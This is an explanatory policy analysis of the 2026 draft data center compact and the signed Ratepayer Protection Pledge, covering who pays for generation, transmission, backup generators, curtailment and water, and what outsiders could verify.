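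*AI for AI* (2026), a modeling paper on power supply for data centers, adds a financial reason for delay. Each new plant lowers the market price of electricity, which reduces the earnings of every other plant the investor owns. An investor with many plants may therefore build more slowly than demand grows, even when equipment and permits are available. The draft's clause could help here, because a technology company that owns few power plants has little such income to protect and, as a large buyer of electricity, gains from a lower price.

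The new plant also has to be additional, meaning nobody would have built it otherwise. If a data center buys the output of an existing nuclear plant, other customers lose that supply and the shortage remains. The draft reportedly refers to new generation, which avoids this problem. But a technology company could still pay for a new plant that an ordinary developer was about to build, or buy the turbines that the developer would have used.

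Liu and Mays modeled this problem with two neighboring capacity markets, one resembling PJM's and the other New York's, whose developers buy from the same limited supply of equipment. They then required data centers in the first market to build one megawatt of generation for each megawatt of demand. The table shows their results with a price cap in place.

| Equipment shortage and rule | Data center demand added (MW) | Plants built by ordinary developers (MW) | Plants built by data center companies (MW) | New plants in the neighboring market (MW) |
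|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate, no requirement | 3,590 | 5,615 | 0 | 203 |
| Moderate, requirement | 3,590 | 2,025 | 3,590 | 203 |
| Severe, no requirement | 3,590 | 2,291 | 0 | 203 |
| Severe, requirement | 2,493 | 0 | 2,493 | 0 |

In the moderate shortage, the requirement changes who builds the plants but not how many get built. In the severe one, total construction again stays the same, at about 2,490 MW. Other customers in the first market get a more reliable supply, but only because about 1,100 MW of data centers stay away and the neighboring market loses its new plants. Liu and Mays assumed that the neighbor was short of capacity to make this effect visible, so the last column is an illustration, not a forecast for New York. The lack of additional construction is more troubling for the draft, whose clause was weaker than the requirement in the model. The clause included a promise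 to pay but didn't require the plant to come first, so it wouldn't keep any data center waiting.

The location of new power plants also affects household electricity costs. In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) modeled 371 announced projects in Texas, with a combined demand of 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. Texas has no capacity market, so the effect on prices comes through the energy market. In the main case, which uses 2023 weather, the average wholesale price rises from $26.43 to $37.67 per MWh, even though the model adds enough plants and lines to serve everyone. Households pay 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour, of which 1.12 cents comes from wholesale prices and 0.52 cents from transmission charges. If developers can build gas plants next to the data centers, instead of only at existing gas plant sites, the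 increase falls to 0.92 cents.

These figures are rough. The main result ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents with other years' weather. The model covers only May to October, uses an artificial version of the transmission grid, and assumes that companies build every announced project. But the main finding is a serious problem for any promise based on paying for infrastructure, because most of the increase comes through a price that no utility would bill to the data center.

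PJM's market monitor attached stricter conditions when it proposed that data centers bring their own new generation. Monitoring Analytics' *PJM CIFP Proposal* (2025), a memo from October, called for generation that could reach the data center without hitting crowded lines and match its use every hour of the year. The monitor wanted the generation to cover the data center's demand plus a reserve, which at PJM's current target means about 1,200 MW of plants for a 1,000 MW site. It also wanted the plant and the data center to join the grid at the same time. Politico reported no such terms on location, hourly matching, reserves or timing in the draft compact.

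The monitor proposed a fallback on February 10, 2026, the day after news of the draft. Monitoring Analytics' *Proposed backstop auction design* (2026) would have PJM leave data centers out of its main auction and buy capacity for them separately, on 15-year terms, unless they supplied their own. In the example above, the main auction's price would then stay at $200, and the data center would pay for the capacity bought in the separate auction. Joseph Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, later told Utility Dive that companies could not keep even the signed Pledge under PJM's existing rules, and that a separate auction was the only way to do it.

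Liu and Mays disagree with the monitor about whether the data center should have to pay the $365 million. In their view, a higher price signals that capacity is scarce and rewards people for building more. They say it doesn't by itself show that the data center has imposed a cost on others, so shielding existing customers is a choice about who should bear high prices. The monitor calls the same payments a "massive wealth transfer" and considers the rules that allow them unfair to everyone else. The dispute hardly matters for the draft, because the companies would have promised to protect household prices whatever the economic theory. It could matter a lot to a regulator, who would need a legal reason to charge data centers more.

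### Long-term contracts

The draft also called for companies to sign long-term electricity contracts, so that other customers would not have to pay if a data center failed. The contracts were meant for cases where a company abandons a project after a utility has already built power lines and plants for it.

How much it helps depends on the length of the contract. Suppose a utility spends $300 million on equipment for a data center and recovers the cost evenly over 30 years, leaving aside interest and profit. If the company leaves after a 12-year contract, the utility has recovered $120 million. Other customers owe the remaining $180 million unless a new customer takes over the capacity or the contract includes an exit fee. Politico's report gives no minimum contract length. State-regulated contracts and tariffs run from 8 years in Ohio to 20 in Florida, according to a survey cited by the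 Harvard Electricity Law Initiative (2026), an independent group at Harvard Law School. Payments may be lower in the early years, while a data center is still growing.

The report doesn't specify the other party to the contract either. Troutman Pepper Locke took the clause to mean contracts with utilities. These can protect other customers if they include minimum payments, as many state tariffs for large loads do. A contract with the owner of a power plant can help finance the plant and shield the data center from a rise in the market price, but it doesn't repay the local utility for an unused substation. Other customers would also still pay the higher market price.

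### Transmission upgrades

Companies would also pay the full cost of any current or future transmission upgrades required to connect new data centers to the grid.

The simplest case is equipment that serves a single site, but sources disagree about who pays for it now. RMI's *Large Loads and Network Upgrades*, an article by a clean energy nonprofit, states that the large customer always does. But the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, reviewed utilities' filings and found that all customers were paying for $4.3 billion of projects approved in 2024 in seven PJM states solely to connect data centers, according to its announcement, *New UCS Analysis Reveals Billions of Dollars in Unreported Data Center Costs* (2025). The group's *Data Centers Are Already Increasing Your Energy Bills* reports that many of the connections cost $25 million to $100 million each and that some of the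 equipment stands on the data center's own property. The two accounts probably differ because utilities can classify such equipment as part of the transmission system, whose costs everyone shares. The draft's clause would clearly have moved these costs to the companies, however the equipment was classified.

Upgrades to the shared grid are harder, because it's often unclear which customer requires them. For example, a line might have room for another 100 MW. One data center connects and uses 90 MW, then a second asks for 20 MW, and the utility has to spend $50 million on a bigger line. The second data center triggered the upgrade, but the old line would have had plenty of room for it without the first. If the second pays the whole $50 million, a third may be able to use the new line's spare capacity without paying for any of the upgrade.

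RMI found a real case much like this in Virginia, where two companies applied in the same year for sites a few miles apart. A 111 MW project needed a $28 million substation upgrade, while a 77 MW project triggered $140 million of work, including two high-voltage substations and new lines. The smaller project's upgrades cost about seven times as much per megawatt. RMI attributes such differences to timing, exact location and the effects of other requests, including 33 from 2022 that contributed to the need for upgrades. A company that promised to pay for what its data center "required" could face either bill, depending partly on its place in the queue.

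FERC has traditionally avoided the problem by treating the grid as a single system. In a 1993 order quoted by the Harvard Electricity Law Initiative, it reasoned that even when one customer causes an addition, the addition is "used by and benefitting all users". Yet FERC makes new power plants pay for upgrades that would not be needed if they didn't connect. The same test could work for data centers, though it wouldn't settle who should pay in the example with the 90 MW and 20 MW sites. The signed Pledge has the same gap. E&E News' *What to know about Trump's AI deal* pointed out that the White House's summary doesn't explain how much of the grid the Pledge's promise covers.

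PJM plans some lines to meet forecast demand across its region rather than to connect a particular customer, and a data center company could reasonably argue that its own site didn't require any of them. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2026), which represents the state's utility customers, complained to FERC that Marylanders will pay about $1.6 billion over ten years for projects driven mainly by data centers in other states. Those projects come from three rounds of planning, and the projects in all three rounds cost more than $22 billion in total. The phrase "current or future" in Politico's account might cover lines like these, but "required to interconnect" seems to exclude most of them.

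A company that pays for its upgrades may also pay too little for the rest of the grid. Customers normally pay a standard transmission rate, which covers the upkeep and gradual replacement of the whole grid. WIRES, a trade group for the transmission industry, told FERC that the commission's policy doesn't allow a utility to charge one customer both this rate and the cost of its upgrades. A report that WIRES submitted compared the two charges for a hypothetical 200 MW customer whose upgrades cost $1.16 million per megawatt, or $232 million. For about the first 15 years, the customer pays more in total if it is charged for the upgrades. After that, it pays less in total than it would have at the standard rate, and the gap widens every year.

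Other customers can therefore lose money under either charge. If the data center pays only the standard rate and leaves after ten years, other customers cover part of the cost of its upgrades. If it pays only for the upgrades and stays for 30 years, it uses the grid without helping to pay for maintenance. The Harvard group wants data centers to pay both charges. It argues that FERC wrote its policy in the 1990s to stop utilities from overcharging competing power sellers and never meant it for large customers. As a milder alternative, the data center could pay for the upgrades upfront, get that amount back as credits against the standard rate, and pay the full rate once the credits ran out.

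The draft's promise to pay the "full cost" of upgrades covered only the added cost. In the Texas model, even if carried out perfectly, the promise would remove only the 0.52 cents of transmission charges from the household's 1.64-cent increase. Zhou and colleagues also tested the opposite case, in which data centers pay nothing toward the new lines, and the increase grew to 1.87 cents.

### Rates that hold households harmless

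Under the broadest clause, companies would work with federal, state and local regulators to set power and transmission rates that, "in every manner possible", protect households from price increases and ideally lower their prices in the jurisdictions where data centers operate. In principle, this covers every way data centers could raise household bills, including by raising market prices, which the generation clause does not address.

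But the promise is only to work toward a result, since companies don't set rates. They can support a strict tariff in a rate case, or at least not send lawyers to oppose it. That would help somewhat, because much of the evidence in such cases comes from utilities and large customers. "In every manner possible" sounds strong, but if Bowring is right about PJM's rules, a company there could say that full protection was not possible.

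Checking the promise also requires a baseline, the price households would have paid without the data center. If a household's price rises from 17 to 18 cents per kilowatt-hour in the year a data center opens, while gas also becomes more expensive, the data center's effect depends on that baseline. The household has saved money if the price would otherwise have reached 18.2 cents, but has lost half a cent per kilowatt-hour if it would have reached only 17.5. Nobody can observe the price without the data center, and analysts would estimate it differently, as they already do for whole states. Politico's account doesn't mention how the estimate would be made or who would make it.

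The clause's geographic limit is another weakness. Data centers in Virginia can raise bills in Maryland through the capacity auction and regional transmission projects, but a company with sites only in Virginia would have promised nothing to Maryland households. The clause also leaves out small businesses, since it refers to residential prices.

### Leased data centers

The draft applied to data centers that a company owned and to capacity that it leased or operated for another owner. Many technology companies rent space, power and cooling in buildings that belong to someone else, which is called colocation. The draft covered this capacity because a company could otherwise have kept its promises at its own sites while expanding in rented ones.

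This could have carried the draft's terms to landlords who never signed it. Troutman Pepper Locke, a law firm that advises on such projects, expected that large tenants might ask landlords to prove that they complied and to compensate tenants if they did not. Tenants might also want details of a building's connection costs, its backup generators and its part in any program to reduce power use during shortages. Landlords might try to pass the added costs and risks back to tenants through the lease. Since the landlord is often the utility's customer, the lease may be the only way for a technology company to pay what it promised.

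Shared buildings would have complicated this. If a signatory rents 60 MW of a 100 MW building and a non-signatory rents the other 40 MW, it's unclear whether the signatory owes 60 percent of the grid upgrades or all of them. A lease can also end before the landlord's utility contract does. A landlord with a 15-year contract and a tenant on a 10-year lease has to cover five years of payments alone. A large landlord could probably find another tenant, but a small one might default, exposing the utility's other customers to the loss that the draft's long-term contracts were supposed to prevent.

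## The draft of February 2026: emergencies, water, neighbors and faster grid connections

The rest of the draft dealt with problems that could remain even if companies paid every cost in its financial clauses, such as power shortages on hot afternoons and local water shortages. In emergencies, companies would run backup generators and accept power cuts. They would also protect local water supplies and disturb their neighbors less. In return, the federal government would help new data centers connect to the grid faster.

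### Backup generators

Data centers keep batteries and generators on site because even a brief power failure can shut down their servers. The batteries take over immediately and last for minutes, long enough for the generators, most of which run on diesel, to start. Data centers in Northern Virginia have 10,500 diesel generators with a combined capacity of nearly 27 gigawatts, according to the Sierra Club's *EPA Proposes Air Pollution Exemption “Deal” for Data Centers* (2026). That is about a sixth of PJM's record demand of 165 gigawatts, set in 2006.

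Cai and colleagues reported that the draft would have companies support the grid in emergencies by using "noncritical" backup generation at new and existing sites, in coordination with grid operators. The grid would gain far less than 27 gigawatts, because data centers usually install more generators than they need and many sites can't send power out to the grid. If a site draws 60 MW from the grid and has 90 MW of generators, switching to the generators frees 60 MW for other customers.

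Politico's account doesn't define "noncritical". The word could refer to what a site does or to which generators it can spare. The Department of Energy used the first meaning in its 2026 emergency orders, which exempted generators with a critical purpose, such as those at hospitals, 911 call centers, military sites and water treatment plants. A data center can be hard to classify this way, because one building may run a hospital's software alongside AI training. Under the second meaning, each company would probably decide which generators to offer.

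The Department of Energy had tried a compulsory version of the idea shortly before the draft became public. Energy Secretary Chris Wright complained in December 2025 that 35 gigawatts of backup generators were "just sitting there" (Wittenberg, *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators*, 2026). On January 22, with Winter Storm Fern approaching, he asked grid operators to prepare to use generators at data centers and other large sites (Department of Energy, *Energy Secretary Prepares to Unleash Backup Generation Ahead of Winter Storm Fern*, 2026). Operators could request an emergency order under Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the energy secretary require almost any temporary change to grid operations.

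The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-01*, issued for Texas on January 24, sets out the procedure. Grid operators use three levels of emergency alert, and at level 3 they are about to cut off ordinary customers or have already started. Before level 3, an operator must bring every available power plant online and call on customers who have agreed to reduce their use. Under the order, the operator could then direct data centers to start their generators as a last resort. Within one day, it had to send the department a list of the generators it had called on.

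The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026) gave PJM similar powers during hot weather in May. PJM expected to have less than 5,800 MW of reserves at the peak on May 18, and it wanted data centers to switch to their own generators before any household lost electricity.

These orders have produced little documented use of data center generators. PJM did not call on data centers during the January storm or in May, according to *Data center boom collides with record heat, testing power grid* (Wittenberg and Storrow, 2026). The clearest example is from Florida, where about 300 MW of backup generation ran on February 2, according to *Energy Department Prevented Blackouts & Saved American Lives During Winter Storms* (Department of Energy, 2026). That is less than 1 percent of Wright's 35 GW, and the customers the department names are Publix grocery stores. The department issued seven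 more backup orders that summer, but *Federal Power Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) calls the extent of their use "unclear". Another order followed in October, according to *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026).

The department can already order generators to run, so the draft's clause would have been most useful for preparation. Companies could have agreed in advance on which generators to use, how quickly to start them and whom the operator should call.

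Coordination also matters because a data center can harm the grid by disconnecting suddenly. *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026) reports that 3.8 gigawatts of demand in Northern Virginia abruptly went offline on July 22, 2026, the largest such event in PJM's history. When demand drops that fast, power plants briefly produce more than customers use, which can destabilize the grid. PJM began considering "ride-through" standards, which would require data centers to stay connected through brief disturbances.

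### Limits on diesel exhaust

Air pollution rules limit how much a company could run its emergency engines under the draft without a federal order. These engines can run for unlimited hours in an emergency but only 100 hours a year otherwise, according to Sidley's *EPA Clarifies Rules for Backup Generator Use* (2025). The 100 hours include testing and maintenance, and owners can use up to 50 of them to supply power under a paid arrangement.

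The Environmental Protection Agency's *Use of Backup Generators to Maintain the Reliability of the Electric Grid* (2025) lists the conditions for those 50 hours. The local grid operator must call on the engine under an established reliability procedure to prevent a voltage collapse or overloaded lines. The power must stay on site or support the local network, and someone must record who called on the engine and under which procedure. A shortage of power plants across a whole region would not clearly meet these conditions. The agency once had a broader exception for grid emergencies, but a federal court struck it down in 2015.

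EPA's *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers* explains that the agency treats generators running under the Department of Energy's 2026 orders as operating in an emergency, so those hours have no cap and don't count toward the 50. In practice, the draft's voluntary clause depended heavily on the federal government's willingness to declare emergencies. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 202(c) covers only risks that need an immediate response from the department. The case concerned a coal plant's planned retirement, and a heat wave or winter storm seems much more likely to qualify.

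Researchers disagree about how much pollution the generators cause. Virginia's legislative auditors concluded that companies use them very little and that existing rules largely prevent harm, according to VACo's *Comprehensive JLARC Study on Data Centers Highlights Positive Impacts to Virginia Economy*. Researchers at Virginia Commonwealth University found that the generators already affect air quality significantly and warned that the effect could grow dramatically without exceeding current permits, according to VCU News' *Northern Virginia data center air pollution rivals power plant emissions*. Amazon's permits in Northern Virginia alone allow 4,200 tons of nitrogen oxides, which the Sierra Club compares to the emissions of a mid-sized coal plant.

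That figure is the maximum the permit allows, so it doesn't measure what Amazon's generators emit. But the auditors' reassurance depends on the generators rarely running, and the draft's clause would have had them run more often. Wittenberg and Storrow note that a third of Virginia's data centers are within 500 feet of homes or schools. The extra hours would tend to fall on very hot days, when the air is often already bad.

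### Voluntary curtailment

Companies would also agree, "on a voluntary basis", to let grid operators curtail new data centers when households needed the power. This could mean either that companies could choose whether to sign but had to accept every cut once they did, or that they could refuse any cut. Grid operators could plan around the promise only under the first reading. The clause did not cover existing data centers, although the clause on backup generation did.

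A data center can reduce its demand on the grid by switching to batteries or generators, or by doing less computing. Operators can often pause the training of an AI model and resume it from a saved copy, but chatbot users expect immediate answers. A company with several sites can also send some work to a region with spare power. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which software slowed or paused jobs on 256 AI chips in Phoenix. This reduced the chips' power use by 25 percent for three hours while keeping each job within an agreed limit on delays. The test was small, and idle chips are expensive, so a company may still prefer to run diesel generators.

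A few hours of curtailment a year can be valuable because utilities build for the highest peaks. Suppose a utility can supply 10,000 MW and its existing customers' demand peaks at 9,800 MW. A new 500 MW data center would raise the peak to 10,300 MW, and the utility would need another 300 MW of power plants. But if the existing customers use more than 9,500 MW in only 40 hours a year, by an average of 120 MW, the data center could cut its use in those hours instead. It would give up:

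40 hours × 120 MW = 4,800 MWh

That is about 0.1 percent of the 4.38 million MWh it could use in a year.

In the Duke University study *Rethinking Load Growth*, Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025) made a similar calculation for 22 grid areas that together account for about 95 percent of US peak demand. Using hourly demand from 2016 to 2024, they added a constant new load to each area and calculated how much that load would have to fall at times to keep total demand below the existing peaks.

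| Share of the new load's yearly energy curtailed | New load the grid could serve | Hours a year with some curtailment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 gigawatts | 85 |
| 0.5% | 98 gigawatts | 177 |
| 1% | 126 gigawatts | 366 |

In the first row, 0.25 percent of a year's energy equals about 22 hours at full power. The cuts are spread over 85 hours, so they average only about a quarter of the new load. For comparison, the Department of Energy projected in July 2025 that data centers would add 50 gigawatts of demand by 2030 and that other customers would add 51.

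The Duke figures are best read as an upper limit. The calculation left out crowded transmission lines, which matter a lot because so many data centers are in Northern Virginia. It also treated the spare capacity as available to any new customer, so growth in other demand would use up some of it. A data center that cuts its use at the peak can still raise the price of electricity during the rest of the year.

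Texas made a similar duty compulsory with Senate Bill 6, passed in June 2025. The law covers customers with a demand of 75 MW or more, and the state's utility commission can lower that threshold, according to Troutman Pepper Locke. The commission can order these customers to reduce their use in a grid emergency, or have them disconnected. The grid operator can also require some large customers to run their backup generators or cut their demand.

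A Texas data center could lose its power for ignoring such an order, a stronger penalty than the embarrassment a company would have risked by ignoring the draft. A milder Virginia law directs the state's two main utilities to create programs that help customers of 25 MW or more save money by using less grid power at peak times, Utility Dive reported. In July 2026 PJM's board proposed its own curtailment plan for data centers (Howland, 2026, *PJM board proposes backstop capacity auction, data center curtailment plans*).

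### Water

Many data centers cool their equipment by evaporating water. Evaporation removes heat with less electricity than most alternatives, but the water doesn't return to the local river or aquifer. Engineers distinguish between withdrawal, all the water a site takes in, and consumption, the part it doesn't return. They often measure efficiency as liters of water per kilowatt-hour of electricity used by the computing equipment. A site that used 180 million liters in a year while its computing equipment used 100 million kilowatt-hours would score 1.8.

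"Water positive" usually means that a company returns more water than it consumes, counted over a year and across many sites. Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon's cloud business had all set such targets for 2030. The companies meet these targets partly by funding work such as restoring wetlands, repairing leaky pipes or helping farmers irrigate with less water.

The draft's definition was more local. According to Cai and colleagues, companies would develop or buy enough water for new facilities and ensure that those facilities did not harm local water availability or quality. A company could meet the usual definition but not this one. Suppose a data center consumes 200 million gallons a year from a town's reservoir, and its owner funds a project that restores 240 million gallons a year to a river in another state. The company would report a net gain of 40 million gallons, but the town's reservoir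 would still lose 200 million.

Timing causes a similar problem even within the same river basin. Data centers often use the most water in the hottest and driest parts of the year, according to *Data Center Siting & Transparency*, a briefing from the advocacy group Virginia Conservation Network. A wetland that holds back winter rain may do little for a town in August. Buying enough water for the site could also make matters worse if the seller would otherwise have left it in the river.

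As reported, the draft's water clause didn't mention water used at power plants, many of which also evaporate water for cooling. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that US data centers directly consumed about 17 billion gallons of water in 2023, and that generating their electricity consumed about 211 billion. A company that switches to air cooling can use less water itself but increase water use at a power plant, because air cooling usually needs more electricity. Total water use depends on the source of that electricity, since wind turbines and solar panels use very little water.

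Virginia's auditors found that data centers' water use in the state was sustainable but growing, and that the state could manage it better. Outsiders often lack the figures to check such findings. The University of California, Los Angeles case study *POWERLESS Loudoun County as a Case Study for Data Centers* (2026) found inconsistent and missing information about what data centers consume in Loudoun, the Virginia county at the center of the industry.

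### Neighbors

The draft would have committed companies to "best practices" for noise, traffic and other disruptions in nearby neighborhoods. Local opposition gave the administration a practical reason to include this. In the first three months of 2026, it disrupted 75 data centers worth an estimated $130 billion, according to Data Center Watch figures cited by S&P Global.

WHRO (2024), citing the Virginia auditors' findings, reported that cooling equipment can make a constant hum like a loud air conditioner, which local ordinances aren't designed for. The usual decibel scale gives less weight to low-pitched sounds, so a hum that keeps people awake may be within the legal limit. Companies can reduce the hum with quieter fans, sound barriers or more distance from neighbors, all of which are much easier to plan before construction. Backup generators add to the noise, so the draft's emergency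 clause could work against its clause on noise.

Traffic is mainly a problem during construction, since a finished data center has few workers. But construction can continue for years in places like Prince William County, Virginia, which had 33 completed data centers in July 2026 and 31 more planned. The draft reportedly set no limits on truck routes, working hours or noise.

Companies would also set up AI education programs in nearby communities and public schools. These programs wouldn't reduce data center noise or electricity bills, though they might be useful in other ways.

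### Faster grid connections

In return, the draft committed the federal government to supporting faster connection of new data centers to the high-voltage transmission grid. For companies, this could have been worth more than the cost of everything they promised. A company that has spent $5 billion on a building and chips and pays 8 percent a year for its capital loses $400 million for each year it waits for power, even before counting lost sales. At that rate, paying $232 million for grid upgrades, as in the hypothetical 200 MW case that WIRES submitted to FERC, would be worthwhile if it brought the connection forward by seven months.

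"Support" is vague, however, and utilities, grid operators and states control much of the process. Federal agencies could speed up permits or press for shorter deadlines, and FERC issued its own orders on large customers later in 2026, but none of these steps would shorten the wait for transformers.

Faster connections could also undermine the draft's promise on household prices, because more data centers might open before the power plants their owners are paying for. Curtailment could partly solve this. A utility could connect a flexible data center before finishing grid upgrades and cut its supply during the few hours when the grid was full. As reported, the draft didn't require data centers to accept such cuts in exchange for faster connection.

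### What an outsider could check

Politico reported no monitoring system in the draft, so journalists, researchers and residents would have had to rely on records that already existed.

| Promise | Useful evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Run backup generators in emergencies | Grid operators' emergency alerts and the lists they send to the Department of Energy | The orders don't require anyone to publish the lists |
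| Accept curtailment | Electricity meter readings during an emergency | Utilities usually keep one customer's readings confidential |
| Protect local water | Water utility records, stream flows and well levels | Company totals can hide what happens at one site |
| Reduce noise and traffic | Sound measurements and vehicle counts from before and after construction | The reported terms include no limits |
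| Offer AI education | Information from local schools | A program can exist without being useful |
| Speed up connections (federal government) | Dates of applications, agreements and first power | Nobody knows how long the wait would otherwise have been |

Noise would be the easiest physical effect to check, since residents can measure it without the company's permission. Curtailment would be the hardest to check because, even if total demand in an area fell during an emergency, an outsider couldn't tell which data center had cut back.

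Air permits show how many generators a site may have and how much they may pollute, but not how often they run. The EPA's resources for data centers include no new guidance on verifying running hours or adding up emissions across a campus, according to Envirotech Online's *EPA launches Clean Air Act resource for data centres*. In Covington, Georgia, residents used the permit process to object to splitting one data center's 37 diesel and 33 gas generators between two permits for minor sources of pollution. In July 2026, EPA (2026) proposed ending the federal minimum requirements for public participation in such permits, which would let each state or local agency decide how much say residents get.

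## From the draft to the signed pledge, February to March 2026

On February 11, 2026, two days after Politico reported on the draft compact, two senators introduced a much stricter bill and the AI company Anthropic announced its own promise. President Trump announced the Ratepayer Protection Pledge in his State of the Union address on February 24, and seven companies signed it on March 4.

### A bill to take data centers off the grid

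The senators were Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. *Bipartisan bill would force data centers to find own power sources* (Davidson, 2026) describes their Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers (GRID) Act as the first bipartisan proposal of that Congress to keep data centers from raising electricity bills. Under the draft compact, companies would have paid for the parts of the grid they needed, but Hawley and Blumenthal wanted new data centers to stay off the grid altogether.

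The *Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would cover private data centers with a demand of 20 MW or more. Starting 180 days after the bill became law, a company could not build or run such a site unless all the site's electricity, including backup power, came from sources separate from the grid. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day.

Data centers already in operation would have ten years to leave. Until then, each would need a "Zero Rate Effect Certificate". The energy secretary would grant these for one year at a time, after finding that the site would not raise other customers' rates. A company whose site did raise rates could still qualify by paying credits to offset the increase. The secretary would have to study effects on capacity charges and wholesale prices as well as grid costs. In the earlier example, a 1,000 MW data center raised other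 customers' capacity bills by $365 million a year. Its owner would have to offset that amount each year to keep the certificate.

The bill would also require companies and utilities to publish the contracts that Martin and Peskoe found so hard to examine, including any discounts and tax benefits. Companies would have to publish each site's past and expected use of electricity and water.

Ari Peskoe, one of the two, praised the bill's simplicity in Axios' *Senate data-center costs bill ignites debate over consequences* (2026). A utility can't shift the cost of new data centers to the public if it isn't allowed to connect them. Craig Lawrence, an energy investor in Texas, expected courts to overturn such a law because states regulate utilities. Hawley and Blumenthal seem to have anticipated that objection, since the bill opens with a finding that data centers and their power supplies are matters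 of interstate commerce, which Congress can regulate.

Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a Washington firm, told Axios that the bill could stall many projects already in development by frightening their lenders. The bill's definitions support this worry because they count any site not yet operating as new. The owner of a half-built data center who had planned to buy power from a utility would therefore have to arrange a separate supply.

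Leaving the grid would also hurt other customers. In the worked example's low-cost case, the data center lowered everyone's bills by helping to pay for a system with spare capacity. An off-grid site would pay nothing toward that system, and its generators couldn't supply the grid during a shortage. It would still compete with utilities for gas and turbines.

### Anthropic's promise

In a blog post, *Covering electricity price increases*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude chatbot, promised to pay, through higher monthly electricity charges, for 100 percent of the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers. This included any share that utilities would otherwise pass on to other customers. Plautz (2026), in *Anthropic pledges to cover data center electricity costs*, noted the promise's similarity to the draft compact.

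The biggest difference from the draft concerns the years before a new power plant opens, which the draft's generation clause did not cover. Anthropic said it would work to bring new generation online to match its needs and, until that was running, would estimate how much its demand had raised prices and pay for the increase. It said it would consult utilities and outside experts on the estimate but did not publish a method.

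Anthropic also said it was investing in systems to cut its data centers' power use at peak times. Its promises applied to sites that partners developed for the company's computing. For capacity it leased in existing data centers, it said only that it was "exploring further ways" to deal with the effect on prices. The draft compact would have treated leased and owned capacity alike.

### The State of the Union announcement

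Trump told Congress on February 24 that he had negotiated a "ratepayer protection pledge". He said technology companies had "the obligation to provide for their own power needs" and could build power plants "as part of their factory", according to WHYY's *Trump said data centers should build their own power source*. He didn't name the companies or explain how anyone would enforce the deal, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Trump Did and Didn't Say About AI*. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that "all of the brand-name hyperscalers" had agreed.

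It was unclear that week whether the deal would be binding. Bloomberg Government had reported that officials were seeking non-binding agreements, but Trump told an audience in Corpus Christi, Texas, that the deal would be "mandatory", according to E&E News. Wright said the companies would also "advance some money to add additions to the grid", but did not say how much or to whom.

That last remark appeared in Politico's *Maybe a handshake deal* (2026), published on February 26, which reported that even sympathetic Republicans were still asking the administration for details. Chuck Hufstetler, a Republican state senator in Georgia, liked Trump's statement but called the arrangement "maybe a handshake deal" and wanted a law to back it. He had introduced a bill to stop power companies from passing data centers' costs on to consumers. Kyle Hilbert, the Republican speaker of the Oklahoma House,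 called the arrangement a step in the right direction and said he would keep reviewing the details.

Hufstetler also gave a good reason to think a handshake agreement could matter. He argued that states could more easily strengthen their own laws if companies heard the same demand from the president and their state government. But the day after Trump's speech, a Georgia Senate panel advanced a version of Hufstetler's own bill with fewer protections for consumers.

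An unnamed person who discussed the plan with Politico expected a public ceremony and a promise to be "good citizens", similar to the promises companies had already made to utilities. The person said only the companies' "unwillingness to make the president angry" would hold them to it, but considered that a powerful motive. Democrats were more critical, and Representative Frank Pallone of New Jersey called the plan a "toothless, empty promise".

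Davidson and Portuondo (2026) reported in *Trump wants to move on data centers. Not so much Congress* that Hawley argued Congress should pass his bill because it would make the president's promise permanent. Blumenthal doubted that technology companies would keep a voluntary agreement, and he expected them to praise the bill in public and lobby against it in private. A spokesperson for Senate Majority Leader John Thune said there were no imminent plans to bring any data center bill to a vote.

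Senators also proposed alternatives to the GRID Act. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, proposed loosening federal regulations for data centers that built their own power supplies. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, proposed letting data centers stay on the grid if they paid for the extra capacity they needed. Van Hollen told Davidson and Portuondo that the Republicans he approached all "sort of support the basic idea", but none had signed on to his bill.

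### The signing

Executives of Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI each signed a copy of the Pledge at the White House on March 4. Members of Congress, construction workers and four FERC commissioners also attended, according to the transcript in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Delivers Remarks at an Energy Ratepayer Protection Roundtable* (2026). Trump acknowledged that the event was partly public relations, saying the companies "need some PR help" because people think a new data center will raise their electricity prices.

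Trump described a stronger deal than the one the companies signed. He said they would generate their own electricity and were "not going to be taking from the grid", which sounds more like the GRID Act. Under the Pledge, a company can buy power from someone else's plant and receive it over the grid. Peskoe explained in Inside Climate News' *Big Tech Signs Trump Pledge to Pay Data-Center Power Costs* that even a data center with its own plant usually needs a utility's help when that plant is down.

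He also said the government would approve the companies' power plants within two to four weeks. The Pledge contains no such commitment, and E&E News noted that states are mainly responsible for approving power plants.

Anthropic did not take part in the signing, and it was not among the seven participants the White House had confirmed to Politico by February 26. Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades* reports that on about February 27, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after a dispute between the company and the Pentagon. The article mentions the dispute alongside Anthropic's absence but doesn't report that one caused the other. In late November, the White House list of supporters included all seven original signers and hundreds of newer ones, but not Anthropic.

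### What changed between the draft and the Pledge

Under the Pledge, companies agree to protect consumers from price increases caused by data centers and to lower electricity costs in the long term. The Pledge then lists five specific commitments on power supply, grid upgrades, payment for unused power, local jobs and emergency support. The table compares the White House text with the draft as Cai and colleagues reported it.

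| Subject | Reported draft | Signed Pledge |
|---|---|---|
| New generation | Pay 100 percent of the cost of new generation needed | Build, bring or buy new generation and electricity for new demand and pay the full cost; add extra capacity "where possible" |
| Grid upgrades | Pay the full cost of current or future transmission upgrades required to connect | Pay for all new "power delivery infrastructure upgrades" required |
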